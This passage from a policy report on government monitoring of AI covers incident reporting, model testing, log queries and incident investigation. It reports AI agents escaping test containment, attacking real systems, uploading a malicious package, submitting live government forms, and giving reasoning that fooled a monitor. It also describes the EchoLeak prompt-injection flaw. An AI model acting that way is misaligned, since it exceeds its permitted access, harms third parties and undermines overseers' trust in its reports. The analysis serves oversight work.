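| Security | Protection for trade secrets and descriptions of flaws | Modest | Containment for agents, classified facilities for some tests | Strict limits on who can ask what, and on what leaves the company |
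| Can detect | Incidents that somebody recognises and discloses | Trends in what people build and adopt | Dangerous abilities, weak safeguards, bias | Patterns across companies, and how often they occur |
| Misses | Whatever nobody notices or admits | Private use, and most harm | What real users do with the model | Open-weight models, and harm outside the logs |

### How the proposals developed

Before ChatGPT was released, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) proposed in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* that governments repeatedly measure AI systems themselves, so that officials would notice changes early. Clark worked at Anthropic at the time. Their example was a 2019 NIST test of more than a hundred facial recognition systems, which found that accuracy differed significantly between demographic groups. They wanted governments to run audits like this continuously instead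 of occasionally.

The proposal did not call for access to company records. In a footnote, Whittlestone and Clark say that governments would analyse commercially available products and would not seek more information than an ordinary customer could get. This approach suits facial recognition, because an agency can buy the product and run it on its own photographs. It would reveal much less about a chatbot, whose effects depend on what millions of people ask it.

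In 2024, Stein and colleagues proposed that governments obtain usage data from AI companies. They suggest starting with voluntary requests and passing laws to require information that is critical to safety. Britain's Office for National Statistics already uses both methods. Payment companies voluntarily give it aggregated data, and a 2017 law lets it compel businesses to answer surveys. Voluntary requests are quicker and more flexible, but the companies that cooperate may differ from those that refuse.

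Researchers at Stanford have concentrated on reporting. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues compared 11 American reporting systems and reviewed 21 studies of how well such systems work. They recommend requiring reports only for a short list of severe events at first, and extending existing systems where possible. The FDA would then receive reports of AI failures in medical devices, and NASA's aviation scheme would receive reports of those in cockpits. A Stanford HAI policy brief by three of the same researchers adds that a government can start this way without a new agency or massive spending. The plan is less ambitious than Stein and colleagues' plan because reports contain only what somebody noticed, but a government with few specialists could carry it out sooner.

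Gailmard also helped write *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which first set out the "trust but verify" approach behind California's SB 53. Others want governments to learn of dangers before an incident occurs. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls for compulsory reports on models' capabilities and companies' hardware stockpiles, because a company could otherwise train and release a catastrophically dangerous model without any official knowing it existed. It concedes that benchmarks often fail to capture the capabilities that matter, so even complete reports could falsely reassure officials.

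### Receiving reports

California's emergency services office already receives incident reports. The FDA has received them for decades, and its experience is a warning against relying on them. *General framework governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined the agency's main database of device problems for about 950 devices that use AI, approved between 2010 and 2023, and found it insufficient for assessing whether the devices were safe and effective. The FDA receives many reports, so a shortage of them was probably not the main problem. A new AI office with a few dozen reports should not expect to learn how safe a model is from those reports alone.

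Reports are better at revealing sudden changes, including ones the reporting system's designers did not anticipate. Japanese companies must report certain data breaches to the country's privacy regulator. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026) describes 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. At that rate, October's total would be about 1,600, at least eight times the monthly level in spring. Chance cannot explain such a jump, and many people suspect that attackers were using AI.

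A government cannot confirm the suspicion from the reports. After a break-in, a company can often work out what the intruder took, but seldom whether the intruder used an AI agent. Attackers may instead have found a flaw in one widely used program, or broken into one hosting company whose hundreds of customers each had to file a report. Publicity about AI attacks may also have led more companies to check their systems.

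The regulator could test some of these explanations by grouping the reports by supplier and by how the intruder got in. Suppose 600 of the 830 came from customers of one hosting company. The other 230 would still be more than twice the number expected in 16 days at the spring rate, so the hosting company would account for most of the rise but not all. To find out whether AI was behind the rest, the regulator would need the attackers' tools or logs, or information from developers about accounts they had banned for hacking. Criminals who ran open-weight models on their own machines would not appear in the developers' information.

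### Gathering public evidence

A government needs almost no new powers to study what people publish. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study by the UK's AISI with the Bank of England, examined the tools that AI agents use by looking at the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the main open standard for connecting agents to outside software. An MCP server is a small program that gives an agent one or more tools, such as a calendar, a web browser or a cryptocurrency wallet. Developers publish many of these servers on sites like GitHub, where anyone can count them.

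Stein collected 177,436 tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. A language model sorted them by whether they let an agent read information, analyse it or act on the outside world. Download counts served as a rough measure of use. Tools for acting rose from 27% to 65% of use. Software development accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. The number of servers that could make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Many handle cryptocurrency, and UK AISI's *How are AI Agents used?* points out that such payments may be irreversible.

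The method can give early notice. A volunteer's tool for Google Calendar appeared on GitHub in December 2024, four months before Anthropic offered its own and eight months before OpenAI did. A financial regulator that saw payment tools multiplying on GitHub would have some time to ask banks about them before many customers had agents that could make payments.

But download counts don't show how often a tool is used. A company that reinstalls a tool every night adds to the count without using it more, and a tool that somebody downloads once may run thousands of times. Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers and had to assume that each download meant one use of every tool on the server. Human experts agreed with the language model's sorting in 78% of the cases they checked. The study also leaves out private tools that companies build for themselves, which may include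 those with the most serious consequences.

The method may not stay useful for long. By the end of the period, half of downloads were general-purpose tools, such as browsers, which reveal nothing about the agent's task. Stein expects the method to stop working if agents start to build their own tools as needed.

For now, it is mainly useful for showing officials where to look next. Stein suggests using it for early scanning, followed by interviews, surveys and requests for usage data. Surveys of regulated firms can cover private uses but may lag by months or a year. Company usage data can be broad and precise, although Stein thinks AI providers probably do not monitor the highest-stakes uses.

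### Testing released models

Regulators can learn things from testing that they cannot learn from reports or public records. Suppose a regulator sends the recruitment tool 1,000 pairs of invented applications, identical except that one applicant in each pair has a six-year career break. If the tool consistently rates the applicant with the break lower, the regulator has found the bookkeeper's problem without reading anybody's data. It can repeat the test after every update, which matters because, as Whittlestone and Clark note, a system that complied with the rules last year may have changed since. The test cannot show how many employers use the tool or how many people have missed out on an interview because of it.

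Some tests require more access than an ordinary customer has. In May 2026 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, known as CAISSI by October) signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements allow the centre to test models before release and assess them afterwards, in classified facilities if necessary. The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. Developers often give it versions with weakened safeguards, so that testers can measure what a model could do for an attacker who got past the safeguards.

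Because these are agreements, a developer that disliked the results could decline to renew them. The European Commission has a firmer basis in Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act, which let it demand documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose model. If these are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model, with access to the source code if needed.

Government testers also need the containment that the October practices recommend for developers. AISI's own tests showed this need when the agents took malicious actions on GitHub.

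### Open-weight models

Neither first-party monitoring nor a query to the developer can detect misuse of an open-weight model that people run on their own machines. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), a memo from the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, cites a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers. They showed that publicly available models running locally could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads between devices. If criminals released such a worm, the first evidence would come from its victims.

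A government can at least test what open-weight models can do, because it can download them without permission. NIST lists 2026 evaluations of three such models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. The downloaded copy doesn't change, so testers can return to it when someone discovers a new way to misuse the model. But users can retrain their own copies to remove the safeguards, and testing the official version may then reveal little about the one that causes harm.

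Nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Officials can instead use what they learn from monitoring these models to warn likely targets, ask cloud companies to look for a particular pattern of misuse, or urge software makers to fix the flaws that a model is good at finding.

Matias and Zhang recommend reporting duties along the whole supply chain, not only for the model's developer, to provide evidence of actual use. They also argue that New York's RAISE Act relies too heavily on training costs and computation, and that autonomy, tool use and the setting in which a model operates would be better criteria. A model that is cheap to train but controls a hospital's drug orders may well deserve more attention than an expensive one that drafts advertisements.

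This duty would apply to many small businesses that have never filed an incident report. Matias and Zhang therefore want infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper and common standards for what reports contain. Cloud hosts and larger deployers could probably comply easily. Criminals with private servers would ignore the duty, so breach reports like Japan's would be one of the few sources of information on the most deliberate misuse.

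### How Sentinel queries data it does not hold

The FDA's Sentinel system lets it study patients' records without collecting them. Sentinel works with insurers and health care organisations, called data partners, that hold billing and medical records. According to the Sentinel Initiative's *How Sentinel Works*, each partner converts its records into a common format on its own computers and removes or masks details that directly identify patients. Software then checks the records for gaps and contradictions, and staff at a central operations centre compare them with the previous update.

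Suppose the FDA wants to know whether a new drug causes strokes. The operations centre writes one program that counts how many patients took the drug and how many of them had a stroke within 30 days, then does the same for an older drug. It sends the program to every partner. Each partner runs it behind its own firewall and returns the totals, which the centre combines.

The Sentinel Initiative's *Principles & Policies* allows partners to send information about individual patients only when a question requires it, and they must remove names, addresses and other direct identifiers. The FDA usually does not learn which partner supplied which result. Reusing data for another Sentinel project requires each partner's permission.

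Sentinel covers enough people to study rare side effects. The Sentinel Initiative's *What's Happening with Sentinel* reports that about 138.7 million people have records that are still growing, and that more than 120 drug studies since 2016 have contributed to FDA decisions or discussions. The FDA did not compel anyone to join. According to *Sentinel Initiative as a Knowledge Commons*, it persuaded data holders to join by letting them help design the system, although it insisted on the common format.

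### Whether developers' logs could work the same way

If a similar centre had existed in late May 2026, when OpenAI's staff first saw agents reaching the internet against the rules, it could have asked every frontier developer how many agent runs since January should have had no internet access, and how many of those had contacted an outside address. Anthropic might then have found its January and April intrusions weeks or months earlier. The first number would also have given the exposure, meaning how many runs could have broken the rule, which individual incident reports lack.

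Pooling data across developers would help with rare failures, as it does for drugs. If agents break out once in ten million runs, a developer with 20 million runs a year should expect two cases and might dismiss them as oddities. Five developers of that size should expect ten cases between them, enough to look for a common cause.

Conversations are harder to query than medical records, because medicine has standard codes for diagnoses and drugs. Dates, model versions, network connections, tool use and safety flags would fit a common format fairly easily. But a language model would have to judge each conversation to determine whether a chatbot misled somebody, and Anthropic's work with outside researchers showed how much the results depend on the wording of the question. The first queries should therefore be about what agents did, with queries about the content of chats coming later.

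The logs also usually don't record what happened to the user after the chat. An insurer's records include both a patient's prescription and a later stroke, but a developer's logs would include only the wrong tax deadline a chatbot gave, not the appeal the user lost after relying on it. Researchers could link chats to tax or employment records only if they could identify the users, which would give up much of the privacy that makes Sentinel acceptable.

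An insurer also has little to lose if a drug turns out to be dangerous, while a developer would be answering questions about its own product. The developer could interpret a query narrowly or overlook logs on an old server. The centre would need ways to check the answers, such as staging a few harmless breaches to see whether the totals include them, or comparing the reported number of runs with the cloud host's records. It also could not hide which company supplied a result, because there are only a handful of frontier developers.

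Short retention periods are easier to work around. Developers could run the same queries every week and keep only the totals. For customers whose data is not retained at all, the software would have to count events as they happen.

CAISI's research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes software for analysing confidential data, addresses part of the problem. OpenMined's program PySyft lets researchers analyse data "without seeing or obtaining a copy", according to ExecutiveGov, a trade publication. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes research on evaluations in which the data, the model or the test questions have to stay secret. It doesn't mention developers' logs or continuous monitoring. Because the agreement is with OpenMined, it doesn't give CAISI a right to any developer's data.

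OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports on a pilot of the PySyft software in which the evaluator AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished prompts. The test ran on Google's cloud in enclaves, which are sealed-off areas of computer hardware. The testers could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses. A 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK's AISI used only public material.

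The same technique would allow an approved query to run on a developer's logs without officials seeing them. It would not solve the problem of missing records, because an enclave can confirm which program ran on a file but not that the file contains all the company's logs. A Sentinel for AI is therefore feasible for simple counts of agents' actions, provided someone audits the logs. It could begin with volunteers, as the FDA did, but would eventually need a law to bring in the developers with the most to hide.

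### What public bodies have now

CAISI is small for the work it does. Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion for the 2026 fiscal year, including $55 million for AI, of which $10 million was for CAISI, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress ask for full funding. Gailmard and colleagues report that CAISI's predecessor also had $10 million in 2024. NIST plans to raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million in 2027, according to its *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026). The same budget request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $844 million to $729 million.

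The extra $17 million would pay for 68 specialists at a full cost of $250,000 each, with nothing left for computing. Anthropic and Accenture have each planned investments in evaluation that come to at least $200 million a year.

American agencies have also been losing people. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* from the previous year reported a reduction of about 420 staff. MeriTalk reported that CISA had nearly 1,000 fewer employees in 2026 than in January 2025, and the administration proposed cutting its budget by another $707 million. Besides developers' reports of control incidents, CISA is preparing to receive mandatory reports of cyberattacks from 16 critical sectors. The NSA, whose budget is secret, can contribute knowledge of foreign hackers that a civilian agency would find hard to replace.

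Britain's AISI has shown that it can gather public evidence and test advanced models, but it relies on developers' cooperation for anything a customer could not obtain. The EU's AI Office has the strongest legal position of these bodies, but it can demand information only to investigate particular questions and has no standing right to query logs. California's office has little power to act on the reports it receives, but it has begun to attract specialists such as Michael Chen, who moved there from Oxford after working on *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and others.

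No public body yet has both the EU's legal authority and a proven system for querying data. More money would let CAISI run more tests, but would not give the centre a right to see anything a developer wanted to withhold. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, may obtain records that it has too few specialists to interpret.

### Objections to government monitoring

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and politics, and a system built to count dangerous agents could also count users who ask how to organise a protest. Sentinel's approach reduces this risk because officials see totals, but totals can still reveal individuals. Suppose one query finds 12 people in a small town who asked about a certain illness, and a second query, which leaves out a local shop's only employee, finds 11. Anyone who sees both answers can work out that the employee asked about the illness. The centre would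 have to refuse queries that return small counts and check each new query against earlier ones.

Sentinel's partners can refuse queries, which also protects patients. A law requiring developers to answer would remove that protection, so a court or an independent board would have to approve queries instead. Publishing the approved queries, after a delay for sensitive ones, would let outsiders notice if the questions shifted from safety to politics.

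A central store of chats or incident reports would attract thieves and foreign spies. Governments can avoid creating a central store of chats by leaving the logs with the companies, but if the law also makes companies keep logs for longer, the danger moves to the companies. Incident reports are harder to protect because investigators need the details. A description of how an agent escaped would help anyone who wants to repeat the escape, so officials should withhold the method until developers have fixed the weakness that allowed it.

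Cost is a weaker objection to the cheaper kinds of monitoring. AISI's study of 177,000 tools, for example, used public data and has one named author, who had help from colleagues. Testing and querying are expensive, and governments may struggle to hire staff even with funding, because developers pay far more. Gailmard and colleagues note that when an executive order required American agencies to appoint chief AI officers, many gave the title to officials who already had another large job. Whittlestone and Clark would let outside researchers do some of the technical work while the government sets the questions and keeps the data. They also warn that a measurement team's results may never reach decision-makers, and advise starting with small projects that a particular department has asked for. A project on payment agents, which interest the Bank of England, would be a good example.

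Politicians can put pressure on a monitoring agency through its budget. When the White House budget office proposed cuts to CISA, it accused the agency of being "more focused on censorship than on protecting the Nation's critical systems". An agency that publishes unwelcome findings about AI could face similar treatment. CAISI also has a conflict of interest, because NIST plans to expand it partly to promote America's "marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". An agency with that aim may find it easier to publicise the weaknesses of Chinese models than those of American ones. A government could separate monitoring AI from promoting it, much as American aviation separates collecting pilots' reports from punishing pilots.

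Companies can also capture the agency that monitors them. Whittlestone and Clark feared that industry would end up assessing itself if governments stayed out, but a government that depends on voluntary access has a reason to keep developers happy. People also move between government and industry. One contributor to *Trust but Verify* now works at Anthropic, and another, an adviser, works at OpenAI. Such moves spread scarce expertise, and banning them would make hiring even harder. A waiting period before officials can join a company they have monitored would do less harm.

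Secrecy makes regulatory capture harder to notice. Stein and colleagues point out that commercial interests have sometimes conflicted with public safety in other industries where governments promised companies full confidentiality. A legal right to data would make officials less dependent on developers' goodwill, and a duty to publish totals for each company would let outsiders see whether the agency was using that right.

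## How a single incident is investigated

A government with the right to see a developer's records still has to work out from them what happened in each case. An investigator preserves the evidence, reconstructs the order of events, and establishes which agent acted and who was running it. The investigator can then separate the causes, recommend changes and, some months later, check that they were made. These steps rarely happen strictly in that order. For example, Anthropic explained three intrusions by its models in July 2026, six days after finding them, and withdrew part of that explanation in September.

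### Preserving the evidence

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) identifies three kinds of information that investigators need: logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of the tools the agent used. Sidhu and colleagues add the organisation's records showing, for example, who approved a change and who was supposed to receive a warning.

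| Record | What it can show | How investigators lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and standing instructions | What people asked the agent to do | The developer deletes its logs or never keeps any |
| Tool calls and the responses to them | What the agent did and what came back | The company that runs the tools keeps a separate log |
| Reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working out its next step | The reasons the agent gave | The developer deletes them or treats them as a trade secret |
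| Permissions and passwords | What the agent could reach, and who gave it access | Staff repair the settings before anyone copies them |
| Model and software versions | Which system acted, and what had changed recently | The developer updates the software or retires the model |
| Monitor alerts | When somebody could have known | Alerts expire, or go to another company |
| Human decisions | Who saw an alert and what they did about it | Staff decide in a call and write nothing down |

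The records deleted after short retention periods are mainly prompts, tool calls and reasoning traces, because these can contain personal data. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers keep complete logs for a default period and extend it if an event needs investigating. They also suggest longer periods where an incident is more likely or could be more severe, for example when an agent helps with financial decisions or can make purchases from a user's account.

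In 2025 Anthropic usually kept business customers' data for 30 days, but could keep it for up to two years if it detected a violation of its policies. The extension helps only if Anthropic detects the violation within the first 30 days. Anthropic took longer than that to find the false homicide tip, but still had the transcript because it came from the company's own tests. If a customer's agent had done the same thing, there might have been no transcript left to examine.

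Evidence can also be spread across companies. After an intrusion during a test, the developer may have the transcript, the partner that built the test knows how it set up the network, and the victim has the server logs. Anthropic blamed its July cases partly on a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, about internet access. An investigator needs both companies' messages to explain such a misunderstanding.

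Even a complete activity log leaves out some information. Ezell and colleagues point out that if an agent works through a browser, the log may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a website's data policy in an earlier session. They therefore want developers to record the state of each tool before, during and after the agent uses it, including details such as the contents of a shopping cart.

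### Sorting the causes

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

*System factors* are features of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next: its training data and feedback, the training methods, the developer's standing instructions, and the scaffolding (the software that connects the model to its tools). In April 2025, for example, an OpenAI update made the model GPT-4o flatter its users. OpenAI had all the records but could only hypothesize that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had combined to cause this.

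*Contextual factors* are specific to one use, such as an unclear task, a tool that fails or a web page with hidden instructions. *Cognitive errors* are visible failures in what the agent observes, understands, decides or does. The term describes behaviour and doesn't imply a human-like mind. The categories can overlap, and Ezell and colleagues advise analysts to choose whichever category best helps them find a remedy.

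One test case for the framework is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract private data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Public accounts show that Copilot's filters failed, but not whether the model mistook the attacker's commands for the user's or recognized them as malicious and followed them anyway.

Even more questions remain about the visa applications that Claude submitted to the US State Department's live site. Anthropic gave less detail about its October cases than it otherwise would have, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in the organisations' systems. Press reports give the number of applications and the months involved, and say that the practice sites failed.

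| Possible cause | What the public record shows | What it does not settle |
|---|---|---|
| System: training | Nothing specific to this case | Whether training had rewarded finishing a task by any available route |
| System: instructions and scaffolding | No control stopped the submissions | Whether the instructions prohibited them, and whether a filter existed and failed |
| Context: task | The agents had practice environments to work in | The exact wording of the task, and whether submitting a form counted as success |
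| Context: tools and information | The practice environments failed to load, and the agents could reach the live site | Why they failed, and what the agents saw when they did |
| Cognitive: observation and understanding | The agents treated the live form as something to fill in | Whether their reasoning identified the site as real |
| Cognitive: decision and action | They submitted 20 incomplete applications | Whether they considered stopping, and why the forms were incomplete |

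Two explanations fit these facts. The agents may have mistaken the live site for the practice one, in which case clearer labels on the practice pages might have helped. Or they may have recognised the live site and carried on because the task was to submit a form, which would suggest a problem with the instructions or the training. The reasoning traces might show which explanation is correct, but they are not public.

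Anthropic could prevent a repeat without knowing which explanation is right. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut live web access for its internal evaluations. That works for tests, but the cause still matters for released products because many customers use agents for their ability to operate real websites.

The framework also has no separate category for supervision. Two of the four levels in the aviation scheme that Ezell and colleagues cite as an inspiration concern the organisation and its supervisors. Supervision may be the most useful place to look in the visa case, because the first application, in May, did not lead anyone to prevent the 19 in August.

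Fault-tree analysis, a standard engineering method, can show how such causes combine. The analyst puts the unwanted event at the top of a diagram and works backwards, using an AND gate where several conditions must all hold and an OR gate where any one is enough. A simple tree for the visa case would have an AND gate over three conditions: the practice site fails, the agent opens the live site, and the agent submits the form without being blocked. An OR gate could join the possible causes of the practice site's failure, such as a server fault or a wrong address. Suppose the practice site fails in 1% of runs, the agent opens the live site in 10% of those, and it submits the form in half of the runs where it opens the live site. The chance of a live application is then 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5, or one in 2,000 runs. Removing any condition under the AND gate prevents the event, so cutting web access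 works because it stops the agent from opening the live site.

A fault tree is less helpful when no part has clearly broken. An agent that competently submits a form to the wrong site may have worked as designed. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) instead looks for ways in which control over a process can fail, including when a controller acts on a wrong picture of the situation. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies the method to AI. In one of its scenarios, developers train an agent to value privacy highly, and the agent then overlooks key threats. In the visa case, investigators using STPA would examine what information the agent and its supervisors had about which site it was on.

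### Why a rerun may not reproduce the event

Investigators can test an explanation by running the model again, but one rerun proves little because a model's output is partly random. If an action occurs in 5% of runs, there is a 36% chance that 20 reruns will not produce it. Conditions may also have changed since the incident. A website may have repaired the weakness that the agent exploited, or the developer may have updated the software around the model.

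Anthropic avoids some of these problems by restarting a model from a chosen point in the original transcript, often after editing what came before. Another Claude model simulates the computers that the agent contacts. Anthropic used this method to re-examine its July cases, and the results undermined some of its earlier conclusions.

In one case, an internal research model stopped its attack after recognising that the target was real. Anthropic's July report cited this as a reason for cautious optimism. When staff restarted the run, the model continued the attack in most reruns, so the original stop may have been luck.

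The point at which a rerun starts also affects the result. During a test, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public registry of Python software. Anthropic restarted the run near the harmful actions and inserted a reminder to deal only with the systems named in the task. The model stopped immediately in 90% of reruns when the reminder came last, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder. Without a reminder, it never stopped. In a rerun that starts halfway through, the model therefore tends to continue what it was already doing, and the rerun may provide little evidence of how the behaviour began.

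Results from a complete replica can also be hard to interpret. In Anthropic's replica of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took such an action only after writing that their environment was simulated, which was true. The lower rate suggests improvement, but it can't show how often those models would attack a real system.

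Reasoning traces can mislead investigators too. In July Anthropic wrote that Claude had believed the real systems were part of a simulation, basing this on Claude's reasoning. Staff later took each response the original run had received and showed them to separate copies of Mythos 5, one at a time and without the surrounding context. The copies judged that 79% came from real systems. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly identified the evidence as real at only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic now thinks the reasoning was biased towards continuing the task, and that the company should not have made such strong claims based on the model's account. It looked for a single root cause in the training and found none.

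An investigator should probably treat a reasoning trace as one would a witness statement, as useful evidence that needs support from elsewhere.

### Checking that the changes work

Investigators can test some proposed changes against the original evidence. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that detects when a model tries to break out of a test or unexpectedly gains internet access. The classifier then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic ran its monitors on the incident transcripts and found that the new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. A separate monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, missed the PyPI case because it accepted Mythos 5's statements that the environment was simulated.

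A written promise to improve monitoring would not have revealed that failure. But the monitors that passed were tested on cases their designers already knew about. A better check would be run some months later, using new staged breaches designed by someone else, and would include whether the person who received the alert acted on it.

### Who should investigate

The developer usually has the most evidence and can start investigating at once. Anthropic described its July report as part of a "blameless postmortem" culture, in which staff look for weaknesses in a process rather than a culprit. It also concluded that the cases were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, which is the conclusion a company selling the model would naturally prefer. Anthropic corrected that conclusion within six weeks, which counts in its favour, but outsiders could not have forced it to reconsider.

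An outside group brings some independence, though the company may still control what the group sees. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and a Redwood Research contractor examined the attack on Hugging Face. Jackson and Ford (2026) report in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that the three had six days to analyse well over a thousand long transcripts. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They received a much fuller set of data only near the end, and it greatly changed their understanding of what the agents were trying to do. They had no access to the internal model that had run 95% of the agents, so they couldn't test an explanation by running the model again.

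METR's later agreement with Anthropic is better, though it depended on Anthropic's consent. It lasts eight weeks, with an option to extend, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information.

A third arrangement could follow the model of transport accident investigation. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes and other serious accidents without waiting to be invited. It can demand evidence, and it invites manufacturers and airlines to help establish the facts, but it writes the analysis itself. It determines a probable cause and recommends changes, but it can't fine anyone or order a company to adopt them.

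This separation from blame encourages people to be candid, as it does in NASA's reporting scheme for pilots. US law also keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, although courts can still hear the facts the board's investigators recorded. Victims can still sue, and prosecutors can run their own cases. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, investigates companies that the EU may then fine, so they have more reason to say as little as possible.

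*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) groups frontier AI with aviation and civilian nuclear power as "security-critical" and calls for a legally mandated incident regime. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has argued that incident reporting should lead to investigations of root causes, so that lessons from one sector reach others.

A board for AI would have to work faster than its transport counterpart, the NTSB, which often takes a year or more to finish a major investigation. By then a developer might have replaced the model twice. The NTSB partly makes up for the delay by publishing early factual reports and urgent recommendations. An AI board could do the same, but finding independent investigators would be harder.

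### GovAI's seven recommendations

The September 2026 policy brief from GovAI, written by Zaheed Kara, recommends that policymakers:

1. extend compulsory reporting to near misses
2. include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
4. require more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to the agent responsible
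5. specify which data frontier developers must preserve
6. test safe harbours that encourage early and candid reports
7. require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so, and make sure that lessons reach the whole industry.

The case for independent investigation is strong. As GovAI notes, the EU's reporting rules do not require an outside investigation, and the voluntary investigations were too limited to answer important questions. It is hard to decide which incidents are "sufficiently serious" to investigate. If only those that caused serious harm qualified, nobody would have investigated the visa applications, or the warnings that OpenAI's staff saw in May. A board could instead choose cases by how badly the controls failed, and include a few harmless ones each year that are likely to teach something. It would have to be selective, because if each investigation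 took five people three months, a staff of 20 could complete only about 16 a year.

Better attribution would save time at the start of an investigation. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that OpenAI named its own agents as the source five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Operators could attach a signed identifier to their agents' traffic so that a website's owner would know whom to call. This is least likely to work when it is most needed, because an agent that escapes through an unmonitored route may send traffic without the identifier, and criminals would remove it.

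Developers could also keep a searchable record of the network addresses and accounts their agents have used, and answer queries from victims within a day. This would have helped Hugging Face, whose investigators had found the address of an OpenAI server. The record would not include accounts that an agent had created without the developer's knowledge.

Data preservation deserves priority because investigation and attribution both depend on it. It is also comparatively cheap. A rule could base the retention period on how long detection has taken. Thirty days would have been too short for the false tip and for all of Anthropic's earliest intrusions. Six months would have covered the tip and the intrusions in April, but perhaps not the one in January. A year seems reasonable for test transcripts, because they usually contain little customer data. For customers' traffic, a developer could delete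 the text of conversations on the normal schedule and keep a longer record of which tools an agent used and which outside systems it contacted. Once staff confirmed a breach, the developer would stop deleting any related records.

The rule should cover people's decisions as well as the agents' actions. Transcripts can show what Claude did, but investigators need records of alerts, messages and staff decisions to answer Congress's question about whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed.

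## How incident counts become estimates of harm

An investigation can explain why one agent filled in a real visa form, but not how often agents do such things or whether the problem is growing. Regulators keep most of the reports they receive confidential, so outsiders who want to know usually start with public databases, which take most of their cases from the news.

### Where the public counts come from

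Volunteers supply the cases in the AI Incident Database. According to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), they submit news articles and occasionally legal filings, academic papers or social media posts. Editors then check that each describes a distinct incident and group the articles about the same event. By spring 2026 the database had received 5,866 submissions, and 123 named people had sent in 84% of them. Most contributors submit articles they happen to read. In mid-November the highest entry number in the database was 1828, for the agents that probed Epoch AI's website. The numbers identify entries, so the total number of entries may differ slightly.

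The OECD's monitor is automated. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related groups into incidents (events that caused harm), hazards (events that could plausibly cause harm), and unrelated news. The monitor adds articles to an entry for four days, and later coverage is likely to become a separate entry.

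In early December the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,672 incidents and hazards, up from about 18,935 roughly 26 days earlier. It was growing by about 28 entries a day, while the AI Incident Database added about two a day between August and mid-November. Both databases cover the whole world, so most of the difference must come from how they collect and count cases.

Many entries in the OECD's monitor describe hazards that have not caused harm yet. The hazards the OECD listed in early December included an investor's warning about human extinction and a test of an Indian military drone. After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had found weaknesses in encryption, the OECD listed the discovery and a cryptocurrency exchange's fund to prepare for such threats as separate hazards.

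The AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository also accepts submissions from the public. Its definition of an incident, as quoted by Sidhu and colleagues, begins with "a sudden known or unknown event that becomes public". Taken literally, this definition excludes harm that builds up slowly or stays private.

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) runs a tracker that uses language models to classify every case in the AI Incident Database by cause, type of harm and severity, as the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* and its incident timeline explain. The tracker collects no cases of its own, so adding its total to the database's would count every case twice. People do not routinely review the classifications, but the Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared eight models with expert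 reviewers.

| Database | How it finds cases | Size |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Volunteers submit articles and editors check them | Entry numbers up to 1828 in mid-November 2026 |
| OECD monitor | Language models sort groups of news articles | About 19,672 incidents and hazards in early December 2026 |
| AIAAIC Repository | Staff and the public contribute cases | At least 1,478 entries in early 2026 |
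| MIT tracker | Language models classify the AI Incident Database's cases | The same cases as the AI Incident Database |

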